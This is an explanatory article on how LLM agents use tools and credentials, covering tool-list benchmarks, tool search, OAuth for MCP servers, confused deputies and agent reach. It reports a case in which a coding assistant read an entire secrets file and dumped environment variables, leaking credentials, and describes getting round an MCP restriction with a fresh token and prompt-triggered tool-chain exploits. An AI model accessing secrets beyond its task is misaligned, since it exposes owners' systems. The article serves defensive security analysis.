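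Across all the models, accuracy fell from 39% on tasks that needed one or two tools in sequence to 13% on tasks that needed five or more. In 49% of the failures, the agent didn't collect all the required information; in 32%, it never reached a required tool; and in 18%, it made up arguments. Agents rarely called the right tool on the wrong server. The scores are probably too low, because the scoring program rejects some valid solutions. People who reviewed one model's results would have passed about half of the runs that the program failed.

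Both benchmarks have large catalogues but give the agent only a short list of tools for each task, about eight in Kamiński and colleagues' benchmark. Their results show that agents with short lists fail mostly at long chains of steps. Testing the effect of a long list requires keeping the task the same and changing only the list.

### Do newer models still lose accuracy with long lists?

In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on 21 configurations, each a model with a particular provider and settings. The tasks, such as deciding whether an overdue case needs escalating, use synthetic accounting, email, file and calendar records. Each task has versions with 8 and 128 tools, and both include the tools needed to complete it. The other tools look nearly identical to the needed ones but search a different workspace, region or collection, and the system prompt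 explains how to tell them apart. They never return anything useful, so the experiment measures only how much a longer list hurts performance, not how much additional useful tools would help.

In 472 of 3,024 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded with the shorter tool list and failed with the longer one. The reverse happened in 101 pairs, so the longer list lowered the success rate by (472 − 101) / 3,024, or 12.3 percentage points. In these runs, the host program removed the extra tools once the agent had called a useful one. When it kept all 128 tools in the context throughout, the success rate fell by 17.5 points.

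The averages hide large differences between models. Here are six of the 21:

| Model | Change in success, extra tools removed after first useful call | Change in success, all 128 tools kept | Runs cut off by the reply limit, 128 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | +1.4 | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +2.8 | −16.7 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −18.1 | −20.8 | 0.7% |
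| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −52.1 | −50.0 | 67.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | −53.5 | −59.7 | 56.2% |

*Changes are in percentage points, going from 8 tools to 128. The last column refers to the runs in which the host program removed the extra tools.*

Cut-off replies, shown in the last column, explain most of the losses. Xu and colleagues limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, which with many providers includes the reasoning a model writes before it acts. A typical reply in a successful run needed only 152 tokens. With 128 tools, some models reached the limit before making a single call, as happened in 391 of the 411 cut-off runs. Where the provider reported reasoning separately, 70% of the cut-off first replies contained only reasoning, though most of those came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

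Xu and colleagues then raised the limit to 16,384 tokens for the six configurations with the most cut-offs, and their average loss shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. So these models could mostly find the right tool among 128 when they had enough tokens to reason. An ordinary benchmark would have counted their failures under the lower limit as poor tool selection. In an earlier test, a smaller increase, to 4,096 tokens, had hardly helped the two models prone to cut-offs.

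The reply limit doesn't explain all of the losses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18 points even though almost none of its replies were cut off. GPT-5.6 Luna did well until the full list stayed in the context, which may have hurt its performance by using up more of the 128,000 tokens allowed for each task.

Small models still have trouble with long lists of tools. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120. *InData* (2025) tested models with all 100 of its data analysis tools and with only those in the verified solution. Small models did better with the shorter list, but large models did better with all 100. The extra tools may have given the large models other ways to reach the answer. If so, more tools can help even on a task that doesn't strictly need them.

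Much less evidence exists on lists of several hundred tools or more. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kate and colleagues that found performance drops of 7% to 85% with 49 to 741 tools, but models have changed a lot since then. In a more recent test, Kamiński and colleagues gave MiniMax-M3 the definitions of all 1,168 tools in their catalogue. Its success rate was 36%, compared with 44% when it had about eight tools. Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the true loss could be close to zero or considerably larger than measured.

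### Tool search

Tool search lets an agent draw on a large catalogue without keeping every definition in its context. Suppose the calendar assistant is connected to dozens of tools from several servers, and the user wants to move the dentist appointment to Monday. In Anthropic's version, this works as follows:

1. The developer sends all the definitions to Anthropic's service but marks most of them with `defer_loading: true`. The service leaves those out of the model's context, which at first contains only a search tool of about 500 tokens and any tools the developer has chosen to keep loaded.
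2. The model finds no tool for changing a calendar, so it writes a call to the search tool with a query such as "calendar".
3. A search program compares the query with the names and descriptions of the deferred tools. It can use pattern matching or BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. Developers can also supply their own search method.
4. The service adds the full definitions of the matching tools to the context. Three to five tools are typical, at a cost of about 3,000 tokens.
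5. The model calls `create_event` and `delete_events` in the usual way.

Anthropic calculates that, for a setup with more than 50 tools, its tool search feature cuts the initial prompt from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The search adds an extra round. The company recommends the feature when tool definitions take more than 10,000 tokens and sees less benefit with fewer than ten tools.

In internal tests that Anthropic published in November 2025, tool search also raised accuracy on tasks with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less and did better without tool search than the older one did with it. This fits the later finding that strong models handle long lists well, so the 2025 gains probably overstate how much tool search improves a current model's accuracy. The token savings don't depend on the model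 in the same way.

Search can also fail to find the right tool. Kamiński and colleagues measured this by selecting, from 1,168 tools, the eight whose descriptions were closest in meaning to the user's request. These eight included every necessary tool for only 48% of the tasks. The best of the four models tested, a Qwen model, solved 52.8% of those tasks in all three attempts and none of the others, so by the formula above its overall success rate was 0.48 × 0.528, or 25.3%. A selection of 32 tools was sufficient for 75% of the tasks.

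Showing MiniMax-M3 the whole catalogue lowered its success rate by 8 points, but showing it only eight tools selected by search lowered it by 20, so poor search hurt more than a very long list. The comparison is somewhat unfair to tool search, because the program in this test searched only once, using the user's own words, while a model that writes its own queries can try again with different ones.

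The search method matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues had two programs choose 16 tools from a catalogue of 2,048. The one that simply compared words found all the necessary tools in 19.4% of cases, while the one that first picked a service and then ranked that service's tools found them all in 77.8%.

Returning extra tools to be safe can make an agent pick the wrong one more often. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time when a search program always gave it five candidates, and 93.1% of the time when the program adjusted the number to the query and usually returned fewer.

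### Calling tools from code

Tool results also take up context, often more than the tool definitions do. Anthropic illustrates this with the question "Which team members exceeded their Q3 travel budget?" The agent has three functions, which return the members of a department, one person's expenses for a quarter, and the spending limit for a job level. In the ordinary loop, a team of 20 requires 20 calls for expenses alone, each returning 50 to 100 items. This puts up to 2,000 items in the model's context, and the model must total them for each person while it writes.

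With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a script that does the same work. In simplified form:

```
for person in get_team_members("engineering"):
    spent = total(get_expenses(person, "Q3"))
    limit = get_budget_by_level(person.level)
    if spent > limit:
        print(person, spent, limit)
```

The script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. When it calls one of the three functions, it pauses, and the service sends the call to the developer's host program. The host program runs the function and returns the result to the script, not to the model. Only what the script prints enters the model's context, in this case a list of the two or three people who overspent. The model also runs far fewer times, because one script replaces more than 20 separate calls.

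Anthropic found that this reduced average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. The saving in the travel example would be much larger. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information and from 46.5% to 51.2% on GAIA, a public benchmark for general assistants.

Xu and colleagues offer some independent support. In one of their experiments, the agent had to make a chain of 30 calls because each record pointed to the next. The models nearly always ran out of tokens. When a fixed program made the calls instead, success rose by 96.6 percentage points and average token use fell from about 130,000 to 21,000. But the researchers wrote and tested that program themselves, whereas in Anthropic's method the model has to write a new one for each task.

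A script handles only what its author anticipated. If one hotel bill were in yen and the others in dollars, the script above would add the numbers without converting them and report that someone was far over the limit. A model reading the bills might notice the difference in currency. Anthropic therefore advises against this method for tasks where the model should reason about all the intermediate results.

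### Visible tools and callable tools

In the basic loop, the tools in the model's context are usually the tools it can call. With tool search, the model can have more callable tools than visible ones. A tool is visible while its definition is in the context, and callable if the host program or the service will run it on request, even if the model must first load it through a search. In Anthropic's example, the model starts with one visible tool and more than 50 callable ones.

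An agent can therefore have more access than its visible list of tools suggests. Suppose the calendar company's server offers `share_calendar` and the developer defers loading it. The first prompt will contain only a search tool. But if the model later searches for a way to send Anna the schedule, the service will load `share_calendar`, and the call will run with the same credential it would have used had the tool been loaded from the start. Deferring a tool saves tokens and makes the model less likely to call it, but it doesn't remove any permissions.

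The reverse also occurs, for instance under OpenAI's setting that limits calls to a subset of the visible tools.

When an agent calls tools from code, the context no longer contains a full record of what it did. In the travel example, the context shows a script and a few names, although the agent has read the expenses of 20 people. The host program still receives every call, with a field indicating that it came from code, so its log shows which tools the agent used. Which tools the agent can use depends on the full set of definitions the developer supplied and the rules for refusing calls.

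## Whose authority does a tool call carry?

A tool definition limits what the model can request, but the service that carries out the request receives only the request and the credential attached to it. The service accepts or refuses the request according to what the credential allows. The tool and the credential often come from different people, and one may allow much more than the other.

Suppose a company gives its support staff an assistant with one tool, `read_ticket`, which takes a ticket number and returns the customer's message. The tool's code fetches the ticket from the customer database with a key that an administrator created for an earlier project. That key can read and write every customer's records, including addresses, orders and payments.

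If the agent can use the key only through the tool, it can do only what the tool and the key both allow. Let $T$ be the set of requests the tool's code can send, and $K$ the set the database accepts with this key. The agent's access is then

$$A = T \cap K$$

The key permits changes to a customer's address, but `read_ticket` has no code for that, so the agent can't make them. If the agent also has a command line with network access and can read the key, it can write its own requests to the database. The limits of `read_ticket` then no longer apply, and $A = K$. The agent needs both the key and a way to send requests, because the database rejects requests made without the key, and an agent that can't send requests can at most repeat the key in its reply.

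$T$ depends on the tool's code rather than its description. `read_ticket` accepts any ticket number, so the agent can read every ticket in the database, one call at a time. To restrict the agent to the ticket on the employee's screen, the host program has to supply the number itself, as in OpenAI's refund example. If a tool such as `run_query` forwards any database query the model writes, $T$ includes everything in $K$, and the agent can do anything the key allows without reading the key.

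Companies sometimes restrict a tool but not the user account it acts through. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an employee who wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, a documentation platform. The company's MCP connection appeared to block those pages, so the employee asked whether a new API token would provide another route, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The restriction covered only the connection, and the employee's own account could apparently still open the pages. The story comes from NordLayer, a security vendor.

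### What a scope can express

A key with fewer permissions would fix most of the problem with the support assistant, but the service has to offer one. Many web services use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. OAuth expresses permissions as named scopes, such as `tickets:read`.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that scopes are a poor match for tasks because a scope covers a kind of operation, while a task concerns an operation on particular records. When an employee asks about ticket 4711, the agent needs to read only that ticket, but `tickets:read` covers them all, and the service can't distinguish the necessary request from any other that the scope permits. The paper holds that finer scopes can't solve this, because the right record may depend on the task or on data from another server. A service could issue a token for ticket 4711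 alone, but somebody would have to know the number before the agent started. That works if the ticket is already on the screen, but not if the request is to "find the customer who complained about the same fault last month".

Developers can also pick a broader scope than they need. Google publishes the scopes that authorise each method of 517 APIs, the interfaces through which programs use its services. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) explains that when a method lists several scopes, any one of them is enough and the developer chooses which to request. With a broad scope, the developer doesn't have to change the request when adding the next feature.

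Sometimes no suitable scope exists. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined how ordinary applications, not agents, use data from Google accounts, and tested 11 of them in detail. It concluded that Google's scopes are too coarse, so applications have to fetch raw data and filter it themselves. An agent built on the same scopes would have the same excess access, no matter how careful its developer was.

### Where the key sits

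The step from $T \cap K$ to $K$ depends on whether the agent can read the key, which depends on where someone stored it.

| Where the key sits | Who or what can read it |
|---|---|
| The model's context | The model, the company that runs it, and anyone with access to the chat log |
| A configuration file | Usually any program that runs under the user's account, and anyone who receives a copy of the folder |
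| An environment variable | The program that has it and, normally, every program it starts |
| The tool server's process | The server's code and whoever operates the server |
| A separate broker | The broker, which sends the request itself or hands out a short-lived token |

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. An agent with a command line can usually read environment variables and configuration files, so a single command can bring a key stored in either place into the model's context. If a local tool server runs under the same account, the agent may be able to find the server's key as well.

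Ambient authority is permission that a program has because of where it runs, without presenting a credential for a particular task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to skills, which inherit all the permissions of the host process. Coding agents have a great deal of ambient authority. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists what they typically find on a developer's machine: a key for logging in to other computers, a GitHub token, a profile for a cloud service and a token for publishing packages. The developer set these up for their own work and may never have decided to give them to an agent. They are also bearer secrets, which anyone with a copy can use from any machine.

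Keys also leak, often through ordinary programming habits. Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, partly by running them in a sandbox with fake credentials, and found that 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials. The leak was accidental in 437 of these skills, and the other 83 were malicious. Of the accidental leaks, 73.5% came from `print` and similar debugging commands. A printed key does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent's host program returns whatever a script prints as the tool result. The key then enters the context, goes to the company that runs the model, and stays available to anyone who asks the agent for it.

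Permission prompts can also leave copies of credentials. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command in a settings file inside the project folder. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives an example in which the saved command contains an access token. Claude Code has a rule to keep the file out of shared code, but it stores the rule on the developer's own machine, not in the project. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on GitHub and 2,539 secrets across 1,994 repositories, about 2% of the repositories with such a file.

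Some developers put keys directly into the instruction files that coding agents read to learn a project's rules. Radware's *The New .env* reports hundreds of public projects with a live password or key in such a file. Radware and Apiiro both sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

### One token wanted, every secret read

TechRadar's November 2026 article also describes an agent that had a legitimate reason to open a file of secrets. A software test engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some proposed changes. Following the project's instructions, the assistant opened a configuration file to get a GitLab access token. The file also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's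 contents went to an external AI service.

In one session, the assistant was working in a fresh copy of the project that didn't contain the file. It retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed further passwords and credentials. It then acknowledged that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

This finding also comes from NordLayer, based on sessions that the vendor's AI Scout observed. TechRadar names neither the company nor the assistant, and it mentions no misuse of the credentials. One case also can't show how common the behaviour is. But this can happen without an attacker or unusual model behaviour, because operating systems normally grant permission to read a whole file rather than single lines. An agent allowed to fetch one token from a file can therefore read the other credentials in it, and each of those could give access to more systems.

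The assistant could have avoided most of the exposure by using a short script to load only the GitLab token from the file and attach it to the request without printing anything. The model would then have received only GitLab's response. This limits accidental exposure, but the agent still has permission to read the rest of the file. Storing the GitLab token separately would remove the need to open the file at all.

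### The user's authority or the agent's own

A credential also determines whose permissions the service applies. Suppose Maria works in support and may see only Danish customers. She could sign in and let the assistant obtain a delegated token, which represents her authority. The database would then apply her limits, and a request for a Norwegian customer's ticket would fail. If the assistant instead used a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, every employee's requests would arrive under the same identity.

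A shared service account has to cover everything that any of its users needs, so it usually has more access than any one of them. The database can't apply Maria's limits because it receives no information about her. The assistant's developer has to rebuild those limits in the host program, and if one check is missing, Maria can read records through the assistant that she couldn't open herself.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, describes a delegated token as the owner's authority on loan, with limited use and duration. OAuth records the owner's consent only once, when it issues the grant, but the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later, in ways the owner never expected. Ganesan points out that services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for. If the agent closes the wrong ticket with Maria's token, the log may list Maria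 as the person who closed it. With a service account, the log would list the assistant but not the employee who made the request. An OAuth extension called token exchange addresses this by letting a token identify both the user and the program acting for them.

A delegated token can give an agent more access than a service account would. If an administrator signs in and approves broad scopes, the agent may be able to change the whole database, whereas a service account limited to reading tickets could not. A service account also suits tasks that run with no user present, such as summarising new tickets every night, provided its scope fits the job and somebody deletes the account when it is no longer needed.

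Companies can easily forget to delete unused agents. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, the head of Token Security, another vendor, discusses research in which 65.4% of companies' agentic chatbots had never been used but still had working credentials.

### MCP authorization, step by step

Suppose the company that makes the ticket software runs a remote MCP server, and Maria's assistant connects to it for the first time. The server can require OAuth in the form that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies. This involves the client in the host program, the MCP server, and an authorization server, which signs users in and issues tokens. The authorization server may belong to another organisation, such as Maria's employer.

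**Discovery.** The client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.desk.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="tickets:read"
```

The refusal includes an address and the scope that the request needs. The client fetches the document at that address, which names the authorization server. It then fetches a description of the authorization server, which lists the addresses for signing in and obtaining tokens.

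The client has to identify itself to the authorization server. If the two have no earlier relationship, the client can use a web address as its identifier, and the server reads a description of the application at that address. Dissanayaka stresses that this identifies the application but does not prove which copy of it is calling.

**Consent.** The client opens the authorization server's page in Maria's browser. The request includes the scopes, a `resource` field with the address of the MCP server, and the hash of a random secret. Nobody can work out the secret from the hash. Maria signs in and approves the access.

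The browser returns a one-time code to the client. If the response also names the authorization server that issued the code, the client must check that name. This check, which became compulsory in July 2026, stops a hostile authorization server from obtaining a code that another server issued. The client then exchanges the code and the original random secret for an access token, so someone who intercepts only the code can't redeem it.

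The client attaches the token to every request. The server checks that the token is valid, that it was meant for this server, and that its scopes cover the operation.

The model takes no part in this and never needs the token in its context. In the earlier `list_events` request, the client would add the token as another header, along with the protocol version.

The `resource` field limits the token to one server. Without it, other servers that trust the same authorization server might accept the token, and a malicious server could take the token Maria's client gave it and use it elsewhere in her name. The protection works only if the authorization server supports the field and each MCP server checks that the token was issued for it.

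### How a token's scope grows

If Maria now asks the assistant to close the ticket, `tickets:read` is not enough. The server returns an `insufficient_scope` error that names the missing scope, `tickets:write`, and the client should start a new consent request. If $S$ is the set of scopes the client has requested so far and $C$ the set named in the error, it requests

$$S' = S \cup C$$

Keeping the old scopes means the new token can still read. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents this as useful for long tasks whose needs become clear only along the way. The drawback is that the set of scopes only grows, so after the assistant has closed one ticket, its token can still close others until it expires or somebody revokes it. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the client get new access tokens without asking Maria again.

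The specification calls this procedure step-up authorization, and it lets the user refuse each extension. Dissanayaka notes that it is still OAuth designed for a person clicking through pages. It establishes that a grant is valid but doesn't check whether the wider access matches what the user wanted. If the agent has misunderstood Maria's request, she will be asked to approve write access for the wrong reason, and the consent page may do little to help her notice.

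The first request can also be too broad. If the server's refusal names no scope, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the scopes that basic use requires, but if a developer lists every available scope, clients will request them all.

### Why local servers take keys from the environment

The procedure is optional, and the specification defines it only for servers that communicate over HTTP. A local server that exchanges messages through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment. The specification doesn't explain this rule at length, but the reasons are fairly clear. Standard input and output have no status codes for refusing a request and no headers for carrying a token. The host program also starts the server, so it can pass along a key then. And since both programs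 normally run under the same account, a login between them would add little protection.

Local servers can also simplify the handling of a user's own tokens. *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) describes a team that connected agents to Globus, whose services for researchers use OAuth. The team ran the servers on users' own systems, where a component managed logins and acquired scopes when necessary, and users kept direct control of their access. With hosted servers, the team would have had to pass tokens securely, refresh them and repeatedly request new scopes.

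The disadvantage is ambient authority. If the host program passes its full environment to every server it starts, even the local weather server from earlier receives the customer database key. A host can give each server only the variables it needs, but that alone doesn't stop the server's code from looking for keys in files.

### Why servers must not pass tokens on

Many MCP servers relay an agent's requests to another service. A server for Notion, a note-taking service, accepts requests from the client and calls Notion's API on the user's behalf. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, examined 119 servers with OAuth in detail and found that 81 held delegated access to another service in this way.

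The Model Context Protocol forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to the service behind it, although this would be the easiest design. A server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the server to obtain a separate token for that service.

Model Context Protocol gives several reasons for the ban. The service behind the server may use the token to apply usage limits or monitoring, which a forwarded token can bypass. Its logs may also show the requests as coming from the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Worse, if several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can use it to access the others.

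Separate tokens mean that separate programs enforce the limits. Suppose Maria's client has a token for `tickets:read`, while the MCP server's own token for the database can also write. The database checks only the server's token. If $K_c$ is what the client's token allows and $K_s$ what the server's token allows, the agent should have

$$A = T \cap K_c \cap K_s$$

but only the MCP server enforces $K_c$. If it forgets to check the client's scopes, that term drops out. A read-only token in Maria's client is therefore no guarantee of read-only access.

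### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it, because it doesn't check what that person is entitled to do. No one has to steal a credential, since the program already has a valid one.

Some MCP servers use a single fixed identity at another company's service for all the clients that connect through them. Once Maria has approved that identity for one client, the service may remember her consent and not ask again. A different client could then gain access through the same server without her approval. The MCP documentation therefore requires the server to ask her about each client separately before it contacts the service.

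Agents can become confused deputies without any flaw in OAuth. In the Help Net Security interview, Itamar Apelblat of Token Security describes a hypothetical support system made up of several agents. A ticket arrives from someone who claims to be locked out of an administrator's account and gives the account number. One agent extracts the number and asks another to reset the password. The second agent has permission to reset any account, so it resets this one. No program checks whether the person who wrote the ticket owns the account.

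All the credentials in this example are valid, and every call is within its scope. The calls use the company's authority, but a stranger's message determines which account they act on. A stricter schema would not help, because the account number is valid. The reset function has to take the account from the sender's verified identity instead of from text the model read, or refer the request to someone who can check it.

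### How deployed servers authenticate

In studies of how MCP servers handle credentials, the results vary by the kind of server. Zhou and colleagues used internet search engines for security researchers to find 7,973 live remote servers, then tested how each responded to a client. *From REST to MCP* (2025) examined 87 servers that wrap existing web APIs. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers.

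| Count | Static keys and tokens | OAuth | No credentials required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 7,973 live remote servers | 29.0% | 30.5% | 40.6% |
| *From REST to MCP*, 87 servers | 48.3% API keys, 17.2% bearer tokens | 10.3% | not given here |
| Analysis cited by Ganesan, 5,205 open-source servers | 53% | 8.5% | 12% |

OAuth is more common among live remote servers than in the collections of server code, probably because much of that code is meant to run on one user's machine, where keeping a key in an environment variable is normal. All these counts predate the July 2026 specification or cover servers built for earlier versions.

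Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers scanned in July 2026 had no OAuth. The comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' data is 69.6%, which includes servers with static keys because they also lack OAuth. The samples differ, and Padilla's may lean towards open servers because a scanner can test them more thoroughly than servers that require a login.

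A server without a login isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of them and found mostly tests and demonstrations. But one was a company's customer management system, meant for internal use, that gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers in detail and found at least one flaw in the login process of each. The sample included only servers that let unknown clients register automatically, a method the protocol has since deprecated. Most of the flaws concerned registration or the handling of clients on users' machines.

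The best figure for company chatbots comes from a vendor, Token Security, which found that 51% of the external actions it examined used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth.

Excessive scopes are harder to count. A scanner can determine from outside whether a server requires a key, but not what the key allows or what the task needed. The closest independent measurement is of what skills do, not of what their credentials allow. *SkillScope* (2026) looked for actions that go beyond the user's task and confirmed them in about 6,600 skills. Of these, 45% accessed, collected or sent more data than the task required. This figure doesn't show how many credentials are too broad, because a skill can take excess data with a correctly scoped key, and a key with far too much scope may never be misused.

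## How does one more tool or credential change what an agent can reach?

A single call can do only what both the tool's code and the key's scope allow. But agents make many calls, and one result can supply what the next call needs, such as a web address, a record number or a password. An agent's reach is everything it could read, change or send through some sequence of calls, whether or not it is likely to do so. One more tool or key may add nothing to that reach, or it may add a whole database, depending on what the agent already has.

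### Calculating reach

The calculation starts from four lists: the tools the host program will run, the credentials those tools can use, the addresses the agent knows, and the data it already has. An address here is anything that identifies a target, such as a file path, a web link or an email address. A call is possible when the agent has the tool and the address, and the tool and the credential both permit the request. The analyst assumes that the agent makes every possible call, adds whatever the results may contain to the lists, and checks which further calls this allows. The analyst repeats this until a round adds nothing new.

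In symbols, let $S_0$ be the combined contents of the four lists. For each call $c$, let $R_c$ be everything the call needs and $E_c$ everything its result may add. Then

$$S_{n+1} = S_n \cup \bigcup_{c \,:\, R_c \subseteq S_n} E_c$$

Nothing leaves the set, so the order of the calls doesn't affect the final set. The agent's reach is whatever the calls possible with that final set could read, change or send. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) similarly gives each tool a set of required variables and a set of produced ones, and adds the produced variables to the agent's state after each call.

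Suppose Maria's support assistant now has three tools. `read_ticket` returns the ticket on her screen, and the host program supplies the ticket number. `read_wiki` opens the page of the company's internal handbook at a given address. `query_database` queries a database, given its address and password. The host program holds tokens for the ticket system and the wiki but no database password. The wiki has no search function, and its addresses are too long to guess. Maria opens a ticket about a missing parcel, and the ticket includes a link that a colleague added.

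| Round | Newly possible call | What the result adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_ticket` | The customer's message and the address of a wiki page about missing parcels |
| 2 | `read_wiki`, with that address | The page, which contains the address of the order database and a password somebody pasted in |
| 3 | `query_database`, with both | Every customer's orders and home address |

If the orders contain no further links or keys, a fourth round adds nothing. The agent can reach the database even though the database accepts neither of the two tokens it started with. If the password also permits changes, the agent can alter or delete every order.

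The hard part in practice is knowing what a result may contain. Nobody at this company had checked the wiki for passwords, so a calculation based on the official list of credentials would have stopped after the second round. A more cautious calculation would assume that any unchecked page could contain a key, and it would probably include systems the agent could never open. The calculation also treats everything the agent gains as permanent, although tokens expire and calls can delete records. With cautious assumptions, it gives an upper limit on what the agent can reach.

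Security researchers use the related term "blast radius". *SoK* (2025) describes one version of it as the set of all resources a user or program can access in a graph of permissions. Reach also includes permissions the agent gains while it works, like those granted by the password in the wiki.

An agent's reach can also change during a task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of authority: what an agent needs now, what it will need later, what it has been granted, what it can still reach and what it uses. In its example, an agent reads an object, updates a configuration and sends a status message. If the host program never withdraws a permission, the agent can still read and reconfigure when it only has the message left to send. Withdrawing the read permission after the first step would prevent further reading, but the text already read would stay in the context, where the model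 could copy it into the message.

### What one addition changes

The same assistant shows how much a single change can matter:

| Change | Effect on reach |
|---|---|
| Remove `read_wiki` | The agent loses the wiki page and the order database, although it still has `query_database` |
| Delete the password from the wiki page | The agent loses the order database |
| Put the database's address and password in the host program | The agent reaches the database in the first round |
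| Add `send_email` | The agent can send the ticket, the page and all the orders to anyone whose address it has |
| Add `count_words` | Nothing changes |

If $\text{Reach}(S)$ is the reach of an agent that starts with $S$, a new item $x$ adds

$$\text{Reach}(S \cup \{x\}) \setminus \text{Reach}(S)$$

The result depends on $S$ as much as on $x$. `query_database` and the password are useless without each other, so the agent gains access to the whole database when it receives the second of the two, whichever that is.

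Companies that review additions one at a time can miss what those additions allow in combination. In March, a reviewer might approve `query_database` because the agent has no password for the database. In June, a colleague might put the password on the wiki for human staff. If the agent can read the wiki, it can now query the database. Neither person made an obvious mistake, and they may not know about each other's decisions.

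### Counting routes from sources to sinks

The number of routes that data could take through an agent is a rougher measure than reach. A source is a tool that reads data, and a sink is a tool that sends or writes it. The model can copy the output of any source into the arguments of any sink, so an agent with $m$ sources and $n$ sinks has $m \times n$ direct routes.

Suppose an assistant can read tickets, wiki pages and orders, and its only sink is `send_email`. It has three routes, one from each source to `send_email`. If the developer adds `post_message`, which writes to a public forum, the number doubles to six. Adding a fourth source, such as the staff calendar, raises it to eight. In general, a new sink adds as many routes as the agent has sources, and a new source adds as many as it has sinks. Adding `send_email` to an agent with twenty sources would therefore create twenty routes, compared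 with the three it gave this assistant at the start.

Sorting tools into sources and sinks takes some care because some sinks are easy to miss. A tool that fetches web pages is both a source and a sink, because the model writes the address to fetch and can put data into it, which the site's owner will find in the server's log. A tool that edits a shared calendar sends nothing by itself, but it is also a sink because everyone with access to the calendar can read what it writes.

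### When every step is permitted

A sequence of tool calls can break the rules even if each call complies with them. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, give the example of a file reader and a web client that each pass their own security check but together let the agent read an internal document and post it to an outside server. In another of their examples, the data stays inside the company, but the agent passes confidential records from a database to a planning tool that lacks the access controls the company requires for them.

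An agent's tools can also leak private information without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts using three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. The user enters an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment as the reason. All three calls are part of the agent's intended job, but a private detail from the result of the first call is included in the arguments of the third.

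Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of a tool-calling agent and had a program search every sequence of calls up to a fixed length. Without rules about which data could go where, the program quickly found sequences that leaked private information. Such a search can prove that a leak is possible or impossible within the model, but it doesn't estimate how likely a real agent is to cause one.

Checking every pair of tools may not be enough. Schneider and colleagues allow a set of tools only if all of them can run in the same zone of the company's network. If one tool can run in zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C, then any two of them share a zone and would pass the check, but the full set would fail because no zone allows all three.

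*ChainFuzzer* (2026) reports tests of 20 popular agent applications, which had 998 tools in total, according to Schneider and colleagues. The testing program looked for chains of tools that end in a high-impact operation, then tried to write prompts that would trigger them. It found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of them (83%) needed more than one tool. The share may be high partly because the program was designed to find multi-tool flaws. Even so, reviewing each tool in isolation would probably have missed most of those 302.

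### Narrow and general tools

Some tools add much more to what an agent can reach than others. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes tools by the setting they give access to. Narrow tools give access to a constrained setting, such as a single company's API, while general tools, such as a browser or a tool that runs any code, give access to an unconstrained one. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access token. A developer who removes only the Drive tool leaves the other two methods available.

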